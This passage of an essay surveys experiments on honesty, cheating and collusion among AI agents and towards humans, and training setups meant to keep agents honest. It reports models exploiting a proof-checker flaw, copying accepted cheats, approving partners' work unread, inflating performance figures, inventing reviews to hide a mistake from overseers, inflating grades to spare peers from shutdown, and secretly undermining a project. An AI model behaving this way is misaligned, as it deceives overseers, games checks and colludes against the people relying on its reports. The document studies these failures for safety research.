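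The habit of cheating mostly stayed within the conversation where it began. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. A fresh agent that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time. This is expected when the weights stay fixed. It could change if a developer trained later models on the accepted work, because training would then select for cheating. Vaid leaves open whether this would produce lasting misbehaviour.

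In all 84 cases where Claude Opus 5.5 could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may partly explain this, but also mentions work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. So a model's rank in one experiment may be a poor guide to its behavior in another.

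Malenfant found similarly large differences in what models will do for a partner. One experiment used scripted partners so that it was possible to calculate exactly when checking for a danger was in an agent's own interest. GPT-5.6 Sol always checked when it stood to gain slightly from checking and never when it stood to lose slightly. Claude Fable 5 checked in 98% of the decisions where checking went against its interest. But in the full game, without scripted partners, it checked in only 6% of cases once checking carried a moderate charge.

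### Objectors in a swarm of mathematicians

Google DeepMind researchers saw cheating spread among agents without having planted it. Clark recounts in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 472* that they set 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to work on 71 mathematics problems, some of them unsolved. The instructions forbade cheating. The agents could message each other, post on a public board and read every accepted proof in a shared library. After about an hour they had solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

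Nine agents used the flaw readily, five hesitated before joining in, 24 refused and protested, and the other 62 never noticed it. Nearly two-thirds of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw therefore objected. They warned their colleagues, filed bug reports and asked the organisers to take credit away from the cheats. One stopped work in protest. None of this stopped the cheating, because nobody was watching the complaints channel and the agents could not remove a false proof or penalise whoever had submitted it.

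These agents complained about cheating to humans as well as to their peers, rather than covering for each other. This is evidence against the idea that models have a general loyalty to other AI agents. But the objectors may also have been acting out of self-interest. A problem left the pool once any agent had solved it, so cheats were taking problems that honest agents were still working on. The same competition pushed some hesitant agents into cheating.

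In the trading teams, by contrast, the agents shared responsibility for a single result, and exposing the trade would have exposed all of them. The difference fits the theories, since only rivals gain by reporting each other. But this explanation is only a guess, because the two experiments used different models and very different tasks. If it is right, a team reward would remove one motive for cheating in the swarm, but also one motive for reporting it.

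### Rewarding evidence instead of agreement

Companies' accounts of their own models suggest that training can change how agents treat each other. Anderson reports that after agents in a security test coordinated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that training models to work under a coordinating agent was an important reason they deferred to other agents. Anderson also describes a simulated business contest in which Claude models lied to competitors and formed cartels. Anthropic attributed this partly to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents and partly to training for business tasks. The behaviour disappeared in Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic trained without either.

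*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how the choice of reward matters. In this controlled experiment, which uses a game by Shi and colleagues, pairs of agents check each other's work. An agent may approve its partner's work only after reading the complete log of how the partner did it. But the log is too long to send, so an agent that follows this rule has to reject everything. After each round, both agents see a joint score, with 10 points for every verdict that matched the actual quality of the work.

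The work is correct about 87% of the time, so approving it unread earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting it earns 1.3. The agents remember earlier rounds and learn from them. None approved work without reading the log in the first round, but over ten rounds, two copies of Qwen3.6-27B both did so in 65% of rounds. In those rounds, approval didn't show that anyone had checked the work. Luo and colleagues call this collusion, though the agents need not agree to it or want to deceive anyone.

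A penalty for approving bad work would help only if it were very large. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and approving bad work loses a further $\lambda$. If a share $p$ of the work is correct, approving it unread still earns more on average unless

$$\lambda>\frac{4p-2}{1-p}.$$

To deter unchecked approvals, the penalty has to exceed about 11 points when 87% of the work is correct, and 36 points when 95% is. As agents become more competent, fewer unchecked approvals are wrong, so a larger penalty is needed to deter them.

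Luo and colleagues instead trained the agents with a reward that depends on whether the log arrived.

| | Approve | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Log received, work wrong | −1 | +1 |
| No log received | −1 | 0 |

Training also rewarded each agent for getting its own task right, because without this the agents became worse at their work. After 192 practice games of six rounds each, the share of rounds in which both agents approved work unread fell from 65% to 1%. In games where the log was short enough to send, the agents approved about as often after receiving it as they had before training, so they hadn't just learned to reject everything.

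This multi-agent training produced more reliable signals, but it is not evidence for group selection. Under the joint score, the agents had learned to approve each other's work without reading it, and the remedy was to reward verdicts for the evidence behind them. This worked because a program could check whether the log had arrived and so detect every unsupported approval. The trained behavior also persisted when Luo and colleagues paired a trained agent with an untrained one. The trained agent approved work unread in 8.5% of its verdicts, while its partner did so in 69%, almost as often as before.

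## How language models now treat humans and other AIs

To test whether a model's honesty depends on who is listening, researchers have to give it the same reason to lie and change only the listener. The trading teams don't provide this comparison because they had a reason to lie to their manager but none to lie to each other. In an experiment that did make the comparison, posted on the forum LessWrong in July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5 lied more to AIs than to humans.

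### A report on its own mistake

GPT-5 deceived a human overseer in 56% of runs and an AI overseer in 94% when it played "Alex", an AI that leads a team at a fictional analytics firm. Alex has the long-term goal of keeping the team and the company running well. It mistakenly dismissed a warning that would have prevented a problem at the firm, and now has to report on its part in the failure. Alex knows about its mistake from private data that the overseer can't see, and if it admits the mistake, the firm may shut it down or reduce its role.

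GPT-5 might have lied more to the AI because it thought an AI was less likely to catch the lie. To prevent this, the prompt made clear that the overseer would take the report at face value and act on it immediately, without an audit. GPT-5 might also have written less personally to an AI, with fewer sentences about what "I" did, and the model that graded the transcripts could have mistaken this for evasion. The experimenter therefore kept the overseer an AI and added a director, who told Alex about the review but did not read the report or make any decisions.

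| Overseer | Director | Runs with deception |
|---|---|---|
| Human | None | 56% |
| AI | None | 94% |
| AI | AI | 90% |
| AI | Human | 58% |

Merely mentioning a human director lowered deception to about the rate for a human overseer. The two director conditions differed by 32 points, with 50 runs in each. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size could be from about 16 to 48 points.

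GPT-5 also told bolder lies to AIs than to humans. With a human overseer, it left out the warning or wrote as though the work had gone through automatically. About half of its deceptive reports to an AI overseer went further, for example by inventing a review that never happened or claiming to have followed a company policy that didn't exist. This comparison rests on only about 20 transcripts of each kind, and the experimenter chose the categories after reading them.

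The control for tone is convincing, because the report went to an AI whichever director addressed GPT-5. The control for detection risk is weaker, because it works only if GPT-5 treated the prompt as true. During training, people rate a model's answers and sometimes catch its mistakes. GPT-5 may therefore have learned to treat any human in the story as someone who might ask questions later, even a director who supposedly reads nothing. If so, part of the gap would come from a habit of avoiding punishment, as the pessimists would expect.

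Even at the lower rate, GPT-5 misled its human overseer in more than half of runs. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) presents a benchmark of 200 tasks for this kind of lie. In each task, an agent meets an obstacle, such as a broken tool, and may hide its failure from the user.

### Inflating a performance figure

The second scenario involved a lie that is easier to recognise. Alex's team is performing badly and may lose its place to a rival team. Alex has to submit the team's performance figures to either a human manager or an automated review system, and can report the real numbers or inflate them. GPT-5 again lied more often when no human was reviewing the figures. An automated system may be little more than a form, so this scenario is weaker evidence about how GPT-5 treats another agent.

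*Write-up of a recent research sprint looking at factors influencing strategic deception* describes a similar experiment that helps explain why GPT-5 lies in such situations. GPT-5 led a group whose true performance score was 71.3%, and it could infer that a score of at least 90% would settle a budget decision in the group's favour. It inflated the score in about 64% of runs when the group stood to lose its whole \$3 million budget, and in about 20% when the group could gain \$3 million. It never lied when the budget would stay the same or when nothing suggested that the score would affect the decision.

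GPT-5 also lied more often to avoid a loss than to make a gain, even when the possible final budgets were the same. It lied in 26% of runs to keep a \$4 million budget from falling to \$3 million, but in only 2% to raise a \$3 million budget to \$4 million. In both scenarios with human and AI overseers, Alex lied to protect something it already had, so the gap between human and AI listeners might be smaller, or absent, when a model lies to gain something new.

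### Why the result rests on one model

The experimenter also tried other models in the overseer scenarios. Claude 4.0 deceived in 95% to 100% of runs in every condition, which left no room for a difference between conditions. Claude 4.7 and GPT-5.5 recognised the scenarios as tests too often for their behaviour to mean much. Only GPT-5 avoided both problems, so the finding comes from a single model, which was old by late 2026. Claude 4.0's behaviour does show that a model can lack any noticeable restraint towards humans in this situation.

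GPT-5 sometimes recognises tests too. In 14% of samples in Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, it showed awareness that its alignment was being evaluated. This could affect the comparison between human and AI overseers if a named human makes a scenario look more like a safety test. If GPT-5 suspected a test in 14% of the runs with a human overseer, and told the truth in all of those runs only because of that suspicion, this would account for 14 of the 38 points between the human and AI overseers. Unstated suspicions could account for more. But within individual test environments, Apollo Research found no consistent link between voicing such awareness and deceiving.

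### Pupils who favour their own group

An experiment on sharing points found a similar difference in how models treat humans and AIs. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) adapted a classic psychology experiment in which people favour their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. The researchers created 64 agents with gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and cast each as a pupil at the same school. In one condition, they split the agents at random into two equal groups. In the other, they put all 64 agents in one group and told them the other group was entirely human.

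In each trial, an agent divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. It had no information about them except their groups, and it received no points itself. When one recipient came from each group, lower-numbered columns gave more to the member of the agent's own group and less to the outsider, while column 7 gave both the same amount. In one version, column 7 gave both 12 points, and column 4 gave the insider 15 and the outsider 9. The versions differed in how much the outsider lost for each point the insider gained.

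| Outsider's loss for each point the insider gained | Average column, outsider an agent | Average column, outsider a human |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 points | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| 1 point | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| About half a point | 2.84 | 6.95 |

Agents favoured their own group in all three versions, and most strongly when doing so harmed the outsider least. When both recipients came from the same group, the average column chosen stayed between about 6.5 and 7, so agents did not simply prefer low columns. The favouritism vanished when the outsiders were supposedly human, but it could return when agents doubted that the humans were real.

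Unlike the agents in the models of ethnocentrism, these agents had not been selected for loyalty, and their groups were arbitrary. Wang and colleagues think that the model learned from human writing to favour its own side, and that a separate norm of treating humans well suppresses this habit when the model believes a human is involved.

The experiment is weak evidence that AI agents see other AIs as their own kind. The agents were playing schoolchildren, so their favouritism may imitate how human pupils would behave. Telling a "pupil" that the other group is human is also odd, and the label may have hinted at the experiment's purpose and prompted the agents to behave carefully. An agent that divides points fairly may still lie.

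### Lying to protect a colleague

If models were loyal to AIs as a group, they should be more willing to mislead people for another AI's sake than for a human's. *Peer preservation in LLMs* reports a 2026 test of this, which began as a replication of experiments by Potter and colleagues. A model had to evaluate another agent whose work was so poor that an honest grade would get that agent shut down. In one scenario, the model reviewed a year of steady financial losses, for which company guidelines required the lowest grade. Some models inflated the grades. They generally did more to protect agents that had cooperated well with them in the past than agents with a bad record.

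The replication then replaced the other agent with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. Four models protected the human and the AI about equally. They seem to have understood whether they were reporting on a human or an AI, because a separate model could tell from their reports alone in over 95% of runs. The study had at most 100 runs per condition, so it could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points, but it found no sign of strong loyalty to AIs in particular.

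Unlike the copies in the earlier cover-up example, these models had not been selected to protect relatives. Their protection depended on past cooperation and extended to humans, so it looks more like how people treat good colleagues than like kin selection. It is still dishonest, because it misleads whoever relies on the grades.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly undermined a simulated research project out of concern for another model's welfare in 11 of 20 runs. Ten other models did not do this in any of 200 runs.

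### Two explanations for the gap

GPT-5 was more honest with humans than with other AIs, as though humans belonged to its in-group and AIs did not. This is the opposite of the pessimistic prediction that agents would be honest with each other and deceive humans. But GPT-5 had also learned honesty under the opposite conditions, since most safety training puts a model in conversation with a human, or with someone it is meant to take for one, while multi-agent training would teach honesty in dealings with AIs. Whether the result is reassuring depends on why GPT-5 was less honest with AIs.

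One explanation is that honesty learned with one kind of partner only partly carries over to others. GPT-5 learned to be honest with people, and this extends only partly to AIs. If so, honesty learned among AIs should extend only partly to humans. Multi-agent training would then produce something like parochial honesty even if it never rewarded agents for lying to humans.

The other explanation is that the model judges lying to a human to be worse than lying to an AI. It could have learned this from human writing, its safety training or both. If this explanation is right, a model that learned not to lie even to AIs should be at least as reluctant to lie to humans.

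The director conditions can show how far apart these predictions are. GPT-5 lied in 45 of 50 runs with an AI director, which is odds of 9 to 1, and in 29 of 50 with a human director, which is odds of about 1.4 to 1. Write $p_A$ and $p_H$ for the chances that it lies when the people or systems behind the review are AIs or humans. Then

$$\frac{p_A}{1-p_A}\approx 6.5\times\frac{p_H}{1-p_H}.$$

Suppose training among AIs cuts a model's rate of lying to AIs from 90% to 20%. Its rate of lying to humans won't change if the honesty it learned applies only to AIs, but will also fall if the model still judges lies to humans to be worse than lies to AIs by the same factor as before.

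| | Lies to AIs | Lies to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Before training among AIs | 90% | 58% |
| Afterwards, if honesty stays with the kind of partner | 20% | 58% |
| Afterwards, if lies to humans still seem worse | 20% | 4% |

The first explanation implies a low correlation $\rho$ between honesty among agents and honesty towards humans, and the second implies a high one. Real training would probably fall between these extremes.

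### What the evidence says about each explanation

The experimenter leans towards something like the second explanation and suspects that GPT-5 keeps track of whom it is ultimately lying to. The director conditions seem to support this. An AI read the report in both, so a habit of being honest with human readers should have made no difference. But the director also told Alex about the review, so with a human director, Alex had just received a message from a human. If GPT-5 is honest whenever a conversation resembles the ones it trained on, that message could be enough to make it honest.

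The second explanation has another difficulty. A company presumably has human owners and managers even when the story doesn't mention them, and a false report about a failure could harm them. A model that cared about not deceiving humans should therefore have held back from deceiving the AI overseer too. GPT-5 held back only when the prompt mentioned a human, which looks more like a response to a cue than a judgement about who would be harmed. But people also tend to care more about victims they have in mind, so a moral judgement could also overlook humans the prompt doesn't mention.

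Wang and colleagues' norm of treating humans well could be a habit tied to human partners or a belief that humans matter more. Either would stop working if the agent doubted that a human was there. The results on sharing points fit both explanations. A strong belief might have led agents to give humans the larger share, but on average they divided the points almost evenly.

The replication on protecting colleagues doesn't rule out the second explanation. Models that valued humans more should have lied more to save a human if the threats had been equal, but the human would lose a job while the AI would be shut down, which a model might see as closer to death. Models could therefore protect both equally and still care more about humans.

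Human behaviour gives some support to the second explanation. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dvorak and colleagues in which 3,552 people played classic economic games. Those who knew they were playing against a language model were less trusting, cooperative and fair than those who played against a person. Many people evidently feel they owe less to a machine, and a model trained on what people write could pick up the same attitude. But the experiment measured how people played, and a model may have learned its honesty from a different source.

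Evidence that honesty can carry over to new settings is also limited. Training single models on examples of honesty made trading teams more honest, but the measure was what the teams told their manager, so the result doesn't show whether honesty learned with one kind of listener extends to another.

A direct test would train a model to be honest only with AIs, then put it in Alex's position with a human overseer. An easier test could use existing models and separate the listener from the victim. In the first version, a human would read the report but only AIs would stand to lose from a lie. In the second, an AI would read it and the prompt would name the people a lie would hurt. If honesty is limited to the kind of partner it was learned with, models should be more honest in the first version. If they judge lies that harm humans to be worse, they should be more honest in the second.

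Even if the second explanation is right, it describes only how models behave before multi-agent training. A model might start that training with a strong reluctance to lie to humans and lose it if lying to them earned more reward. Agents that learn from scratch in simple game worlds, as in Softmax's plan, would not start with this reluctance, because they would not have been trained on human writing.

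## Which training setups could bring humans inside the group

For jointly trained agents to be honest with people, their training setup needs to keep rewarding that honesty. The most direct way is to include people's results in the agents' score. Developers could also hide from the agents which partners are human, or let people decide which agents stay in use.

### Five setups compared

The table covers games in which an agent can gain by lying to its partner. Each cell gives two predictions, first for honesty among agents and then for honesty towards humans. The self-play predictions are for training that compares whole networks, because the usual algorithm favours lying even between copies. With hidden partners, an agent shares a score with whichever partner it gets and isn't told whether that partner is an AI or a human.

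| Setup | Group scoring | Relatedness | Cost of lying | Parochial honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with shared weights | Yes / perhaps, by habit | Yes / no | Yes / no | Yes / no |
| Team reward for AI-only groups | Yes / perhaps, by habit | Yes / no | Yes / no | Yes / no |
| Team reward that counts a human's outcome | Yes / yes | Yes / yes | Yes / if lies lower the score | Yes / to people on the team |
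| Changing partners of hidden kind | Yes / yes | Yes / while agents can't tell | Yes / while agents can't tell | Yes / while agents can't tell |
| Humans choose the agents | No / where people can check | No / where people can check | No / where people can check | No / where people can check |

In the two AI-only setups, people disagree about whether a habit of honesty among agents would extend to humans. Those who hope group scoring will produce honest agents expect that it would. The calculation comparing one trait with two showed that this works only while honesty toward agents and honesty toward humans stay closely correlated.

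A team reward that counts human outcomes may encourage honesty only toward the humans it counts. Suppose an investment firm trains its agents in teams with a human manager and scores them by the manager's results. The agents could learn to be honest with the manager and still mislead customers, whose losses don't lower the score. We would expect this if the agents learn parochial honesty, which extends only to their own group. If they are honest only when lying would lower their score, we would expect them to also lie to the manager whenever the lie doesn't affect the results.

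Hiding who is human makes agents treat people as they treat other agents, so it promotes honesty towards people only if something else, such as the shared score, already favours honesty between partners. The views differ on what happens when agents learn to identify the humans anyway.

On all four views, human choice can reward honesty where people find out how each agent behaved, as in the experiments where people gradually came to prefer more generous bots, but it gives agents no reason to be honest with each other.

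### Codes that people cannot read

Honesty among agents is of little use to people who can't understand what the agents tell each other. Agents that learn to communicate from scratch can settle on any code that works between them. Some of the robot populations lit up at food and others at poison, and both codes were reliable for the robots that shared them.

Ngo was fairly hopeful about this in *AGIs as collectives*. Members of a group have to share information in some standardised language, which people might find easier to follow than the signals inside a single network. Ngo suggested that limiting how much the agents can send might help further. A commenter pointed out that a tight limit also rewards compression. Perfectly compressed messages look like random noise to anyone who can't decompress them, because any remaining pattern could be compressed further.

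In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) use a simple game to show where private conventions come from. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine and score 1 with their training partner, but they fail with an agent that settled on a different one. Strangers who each pick a 1-point lever at random match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They do far better with the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one both can single out without talking first.

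Other-play trains agents to find such solutions. It pairs an agent with a copy of itself that sees the game under random new labels, and looks for the strategy

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\,J\big(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2)\big).$$

Here $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' parts of the strategy, $J$ is their expected joint score, and $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping the colours in a pack of cards. A convention like "red means play your first card" fails when the partner sees red as blue, so training eliminates it.

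Hu and colleagues tested this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game worth up to 25 points in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Self-play agents scored about 24 with their training partners and 2.5 with agents trained separately by the same method. In one pair, an agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Other-play raised the score between separately trained agents to 15.3, and to 22.1 when the agents also practised predicting which of their cards were playable.

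Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, which had averaged 21 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. Being understood by separately trained AIs evidently doesn't make an agent understandable to people.

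Other-play removes only the conventions that relabelling disrupts. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that swapping colours doesn't disrupt. The developer also has to know the game's symmetries in advance. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) addresses this by learning the symmetries.

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether agents from different developers could coordinate if every developer used other-play. They wrote 22 versions of the method, kept the 11 that worked well enough, and trained eight agents with each. In the cooperative game Yokai, pairs of agents trained with different versions scored 4.85 points on average, compared with 4.89 for pairs trained with the same version. No people took part, so the result only shows how well AIs coordinate with each other.

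Language models already write in human language, so for them the risk is that familiar words change their meaning. If a team scores just as well without a check, the team reward doesn't train agents to say "I checked this" only when they did. When agents learned to approve each other's work unread, "approve" no longer meant that anyone had read it. If a person on the team had to act on the messages, agents would have a reason to keep the usual meanings.

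### Practice with many kinds of partner

An agent can also prepare for people by practising with a wide range of partners. Strouse, McKee and colleagues did this in a game based on Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and a score (*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, 2021). They trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved a copy of each at the start, middle and end of its training. They then trained a new agent to work with all of these fixed copies, a method they called fictitious co-play.

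Practising with clumsy partners as well as fully trained ones more than doubled the number of dishes the new agent and a program that imitated human play delivered together, from 4.7 per game to 10.6. In a study with 114 people, participants delivered more dishes with fictitious co-play agents than with agents trained by self-play or with an imitation of human play. They also preferred the fictitious co-play agents as partners.

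An agent can work smoothly with someone without caring about what they want. Strouse and colleagues warned that their method does not guarantee that the agent's behaviour fits its partner's preferences or welfare. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. The agent's practice partners all made onion soup because it takes fewer moves, so the trained agent spoils the person's plan. One remedy, which *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) lists among existing methods, is to give each practice partner random extra rewards so that some come to prefer tomatoes.

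The same problem affects any team reward that is meant to include humans. A score that counts soups delivered measures what the developer thinks the person wants, so an agent could raise it by misleading a person who wants something else.

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) varied the kitchens instead of the partners, using a program that can generate about $10^{17}$ layouts. Agents trained by self-play across many layouts worked better with people than agents trained with a varied population of partners in one kitchen. This is encouraging because it suggests that an agent can learn general habits of cooperation from copies of itself if it has to use them in enough different situations.

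But varied environments do not always prevent private conventions. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a game in which two agents have to meet at one of two places. Agents trained by self-play in varied environments coped with new places but did much worse with new partners. When both were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with both varied environments and varied partners. In Overcooked, 73 people scored highest with agents trained with both kinds of variety, and rated them as more adaptable and less frustrating than the others.

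These agents also learned to judge how skilled their partners were. From an agent's internal activity, Zhang and colleagues could predict whether its AI partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and the prediction improved as the game went on. With human partners, the same measure was loosely correlated with how much Overcooked experience they reported. The agents acted on these judgments. In one situation, they put an onion in the nearest pot if their partner was skilled, but made sure to finish at least one soup if their partner was not.

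Practising with many partners makes an agent better with strangers, partly by teaching it to work out what sort of partner it has. An agent that can recognise a beginner may well learn to recognise a person, which is a problem for setups that rely on hiding who is human. In all these games the players also shared a score, so no agent could gain by misleading its partner. The experiments show that agents can learn to work with people they have never met, which is necessary for honesty towards them, but not that agents would stay honest if they could gain by lying.

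### Representing others like oneself

Self-other overlap fine-tuning aims to bring other people into the group by changing how a model represents them. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, took the idea from neuroscience, where unusually altruistic people show more similar brain activity for their own distress and for other people's. They give a language model two prompts that differ only in whom they concern. In one, the model plans to steal an item and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob plans to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. Training then reduces

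$$L=\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}\big(a_k^{\text{self}}-a_k^{\text{other}}\big)^2,$$

where $a_k^{\text{self}}$ and $a_k^{\text{other}}$ are the values of the $d$ activations in one layer of the network for the two prompts. As $L$ falls, the model processes a suggestion to Bob more like a suggestion to itself.

In the main test, the model and Bob want the same expensive object, but only the model knows which room it is in. When Bob asks where it is, pointing to the other room counts as deception.

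| Model | Before training | Asked to be honest | After overlap training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The effect carried over unevenly to other stories. In one about a treasure hunt, the two larger models stopped deceiving altogether, while Mistral still deceived 99.7% of the time. The larger models also lost about 5% of their score on a general test of ability.

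These effects are large, but it isn't clear that the models learned honesty. They may have learned to recommend to Bob whatever they would choose for themselves. In these tests, that is always the honest answer, because Bob wants the same thing as the model. If Bob instead asked where the plastic fork was, an honest model would send him to the fork, while a model that treated him as itself might send him to the espresso machine. Critics raise the same problem with everyday requests, such as an assistant that is asked for a sandwich and makes one for itself.

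Carauleanu and colleagues tested whether the models still distinguished themselves from Bob. When a model and Bob had seen an object in different places, the model correctly identified where Bob thought it was in at least 95% of cases. This shows that the models tracked Bob's beliefs, but not that they would respect wishes that differed from their own. An example from an earlier version of their work adds to the doubt. The trained model sent Bob to the right room, then explained that the plastic fork in the other room was a decoy to mislead people.

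Another objection is that a capable model will know it is not Bob, and might undo the training once it reflects on its goals. Supporters reply that ordinary training rewards outward behaviour, which a scheming model can fake, whereas this method changes what happens inside the network. That reply fits the earlier version less well, because that version applied the loss to the model's outputs to save computing power. Carauleanu and colleagues also considered that models might deceive themselves or give incoherent answers to the training prompts. They expect that the need to perform well will discourage both, but haven't tested this.

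They also tried the method in a multi-agent environment. A blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal. A red agent doesn't, so it follows blue. The researchers rewarded blue when red was near the fake landmark, where red gets stuck, and blue learned to lure it there. They then trained blue for another 10,000 episodes with the same reward, but added the loss

$$\mathrm{MSE}(A_{\text{self}},A_{\text{other}})+\mathrm{MSE}(v,v_0).$$

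MSE is the mean squared difference. $A_{\text{self}}$ is blue's network activity when red is out of sight, and $A_{\text{other}}$ is its activity when the researchers edit the same scene to put red in view. The second part keeps blue's velocity $v$ close to the original agent's velocity $v_0$, so that blue can still reach the goal. Afterwards, blue behaved much more like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive.

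The result is striking because deception was still rewarded. But the loss trains blue to act the same way whether or not red is there. An agent that ignores its partner can't lure that partner, and red does well in this game by following an agent that ignores it. The same training might make blue less likely to warn red of a danger.

The group this method creates also depends on the prompts. The prompt pairs so far have featured Bob. If a developer used only pairs about AI colleagues, the overlap might not extend to people.

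### Selecting for obedience

In *Multi-agent safety*, Ngo proposed bringing humans into multi-agent training as a source of commands. Ngo argued that supervisors who can't simply reward good behaviour in such environments should try to shape the agents' motives instead, especially the motive to obey humans. The simplest way would be to add instructions from humans, or from avatars representing them, to the virtual world, with large rewards for obeying and large penalties for disobeying. The essay's series, *Shaping safer goals*, describes all of its proposals as speculative brainstorming.

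Obedience remains a popular goal. *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025) favours AIs that are faithful and obedient to responsible people, but warns that we may not have good enough guarantees of either in time.

The proposal has an advantage for honesty because the developer of a virtual world knows every fact in it. If an avatar asks an agent where the food is, the training program can check the answer every time. In the food game, a penalty of just over 2 points for lying would then make telling the truth the better choice. Humans would also become the only audience with whom honesty always scores better, even if the agents keep bluffing each other.

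If a program judges obedience automatically, agents may learn to follow the wording of a command but not its intent. An agent told to jump might jump off a cliff, and one told to report what it saw might give a true but misleading report. Agents might also obey only because disobedient agents get deleted, and stop obeying when that threat disappears.

If agents obey a voice from the sky, one of them can also imitate that voice to get food from the others. Obedience training would then favour agents that can tell genuine human commands from imitations, but the hidden-partner setup depends on agents being unable to tell humans from AIs. Once they can, their honesty towards humans and towards AIs can evolve separately, so a developer probably can't get the full benefit of both methods.

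### Simulated people and real approval

Multi-agent training uses far more episodes than people could take part in, so most of the humans in it would have to be simulated. An agent that can tell simulated people from real ones may learn to be honest only with the simulated ones. Suppose a lie gains the agent 1 point, and training catches every lie told to a simulated person but none told to a real one. If the agent thinks its partner is as likely to be simulated as real, a fine of just over 2 points deters lying. If something in the partner's writing makes the agent 99% sure that the partner is real, the fine has to exceed 100 points.

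More realistic simulations of people would help. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) builds a model that generates practice partners and fine-tunes it on a limited amount of real human play. But an agent can still tell simulated people from real ones if the developer leaves even one reliable difference between them. Including some real people in training and checking a random sample of what the agent tells them would be safer.

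Real people bring a problem of their own if the reward is their approval, because a lie that they don't notice can raise it.

Experiments with lie detectors show that the detection rate matters. *Avoiding AI Deception* describes training Llama 3 models on simulated human preferences that took a detector's verdicts into account. The models became deceptive when the detector missed many lies and more honest when it caught most of them. They were also less honest when the training method let them explore more, perhaps because they found more of the lies that the detector missed. The later *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* covers models with up to 405 billion parameters and uses the detector only to label the training data, which gives models less opportunity to learn to evade it.

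A better solution, where possible, is to reward the agent for what happens to the person instead of what the person thinks of the agent. The collaborative self-play game could do this if only the copy that asks the questions were replaced with a human. The helpers' reward would then depend on whether the human ends up with the right answer, so a convincing lie would lower it even if the human was pleased with it. This works for questions whose answers the developer already knows, but it is much harder for medical or career advice, whose results may take years to appear.

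### An experiment to separate the views

Nobody seems to have trained language models under different levels of selection and then compared how honest they were toward AIs and toward humans. Researchers could train copies of one model in several ways, using the same tasks and number of episodes.

| Population | Reward during training |
|---|---|
| Alone | Its own result, without partners |
| Rivals | Its own result, with AI partners it can mislead |
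| AI team | The team's result, with copies as teammates |
| Mixed team | The team's result, including a human's outcome |
| Checked | Its own result, minus fines for lies that random checks catch |

Each kind of training would need several independent runs, because robots bred under identical conditions evolved different signals. If honesty varies between runs with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, ten runs of each kind could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more. Adding more conversations to each run would not reduce the variation between runs.

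The researchers would then fix the weights and give every model the same test. The model knows a fact that its listener needs and earns points if the listener believes a lie. The prompt states that nobody will check, and nothing the model says affects its later reward. The listener is a copy of the model, an unfamiliar AI from another developer, or a human who was not part of the training. The prompt introduces half the humans as AIs and half the unfamiliar AIs as humans, to separate the effect of the label from the effect of how the listener writes. The human listeners should risk only game points and learn afterwards what happened.

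Since the researchers choose the facts, they can check each statement directly. A lie detector would be less reliable, because Anthropic reports that earlier detectors did poorly on types of lies that were new to them. Before each statement, the researchers should confirm that the model knows the right answer, so they don't count honest mistakes as lies.

The AI team gives the clearest contrast. Compared with the models trained alone, its honesty should change as follows.

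| View | With copies | With unfamiliar AIs | With humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group scoring, with honesty as a general habit | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Relatedness | Rises | No change | No change |
| Cost of lying | No change | No change | No change |
| Parochial honesty, with all AIs as the in-group | Rises | Rises | No change or falls |

The relatedness and group-scoring views agree on when honesty spreads during training, so the experiment can't decide between them on that. It can show whom the trained agents are honest with afterwards. If $A$ is the share of honest statements to unfamiliar AIs and $H$ the share to humans, a simple measure of how far honesty carries over is

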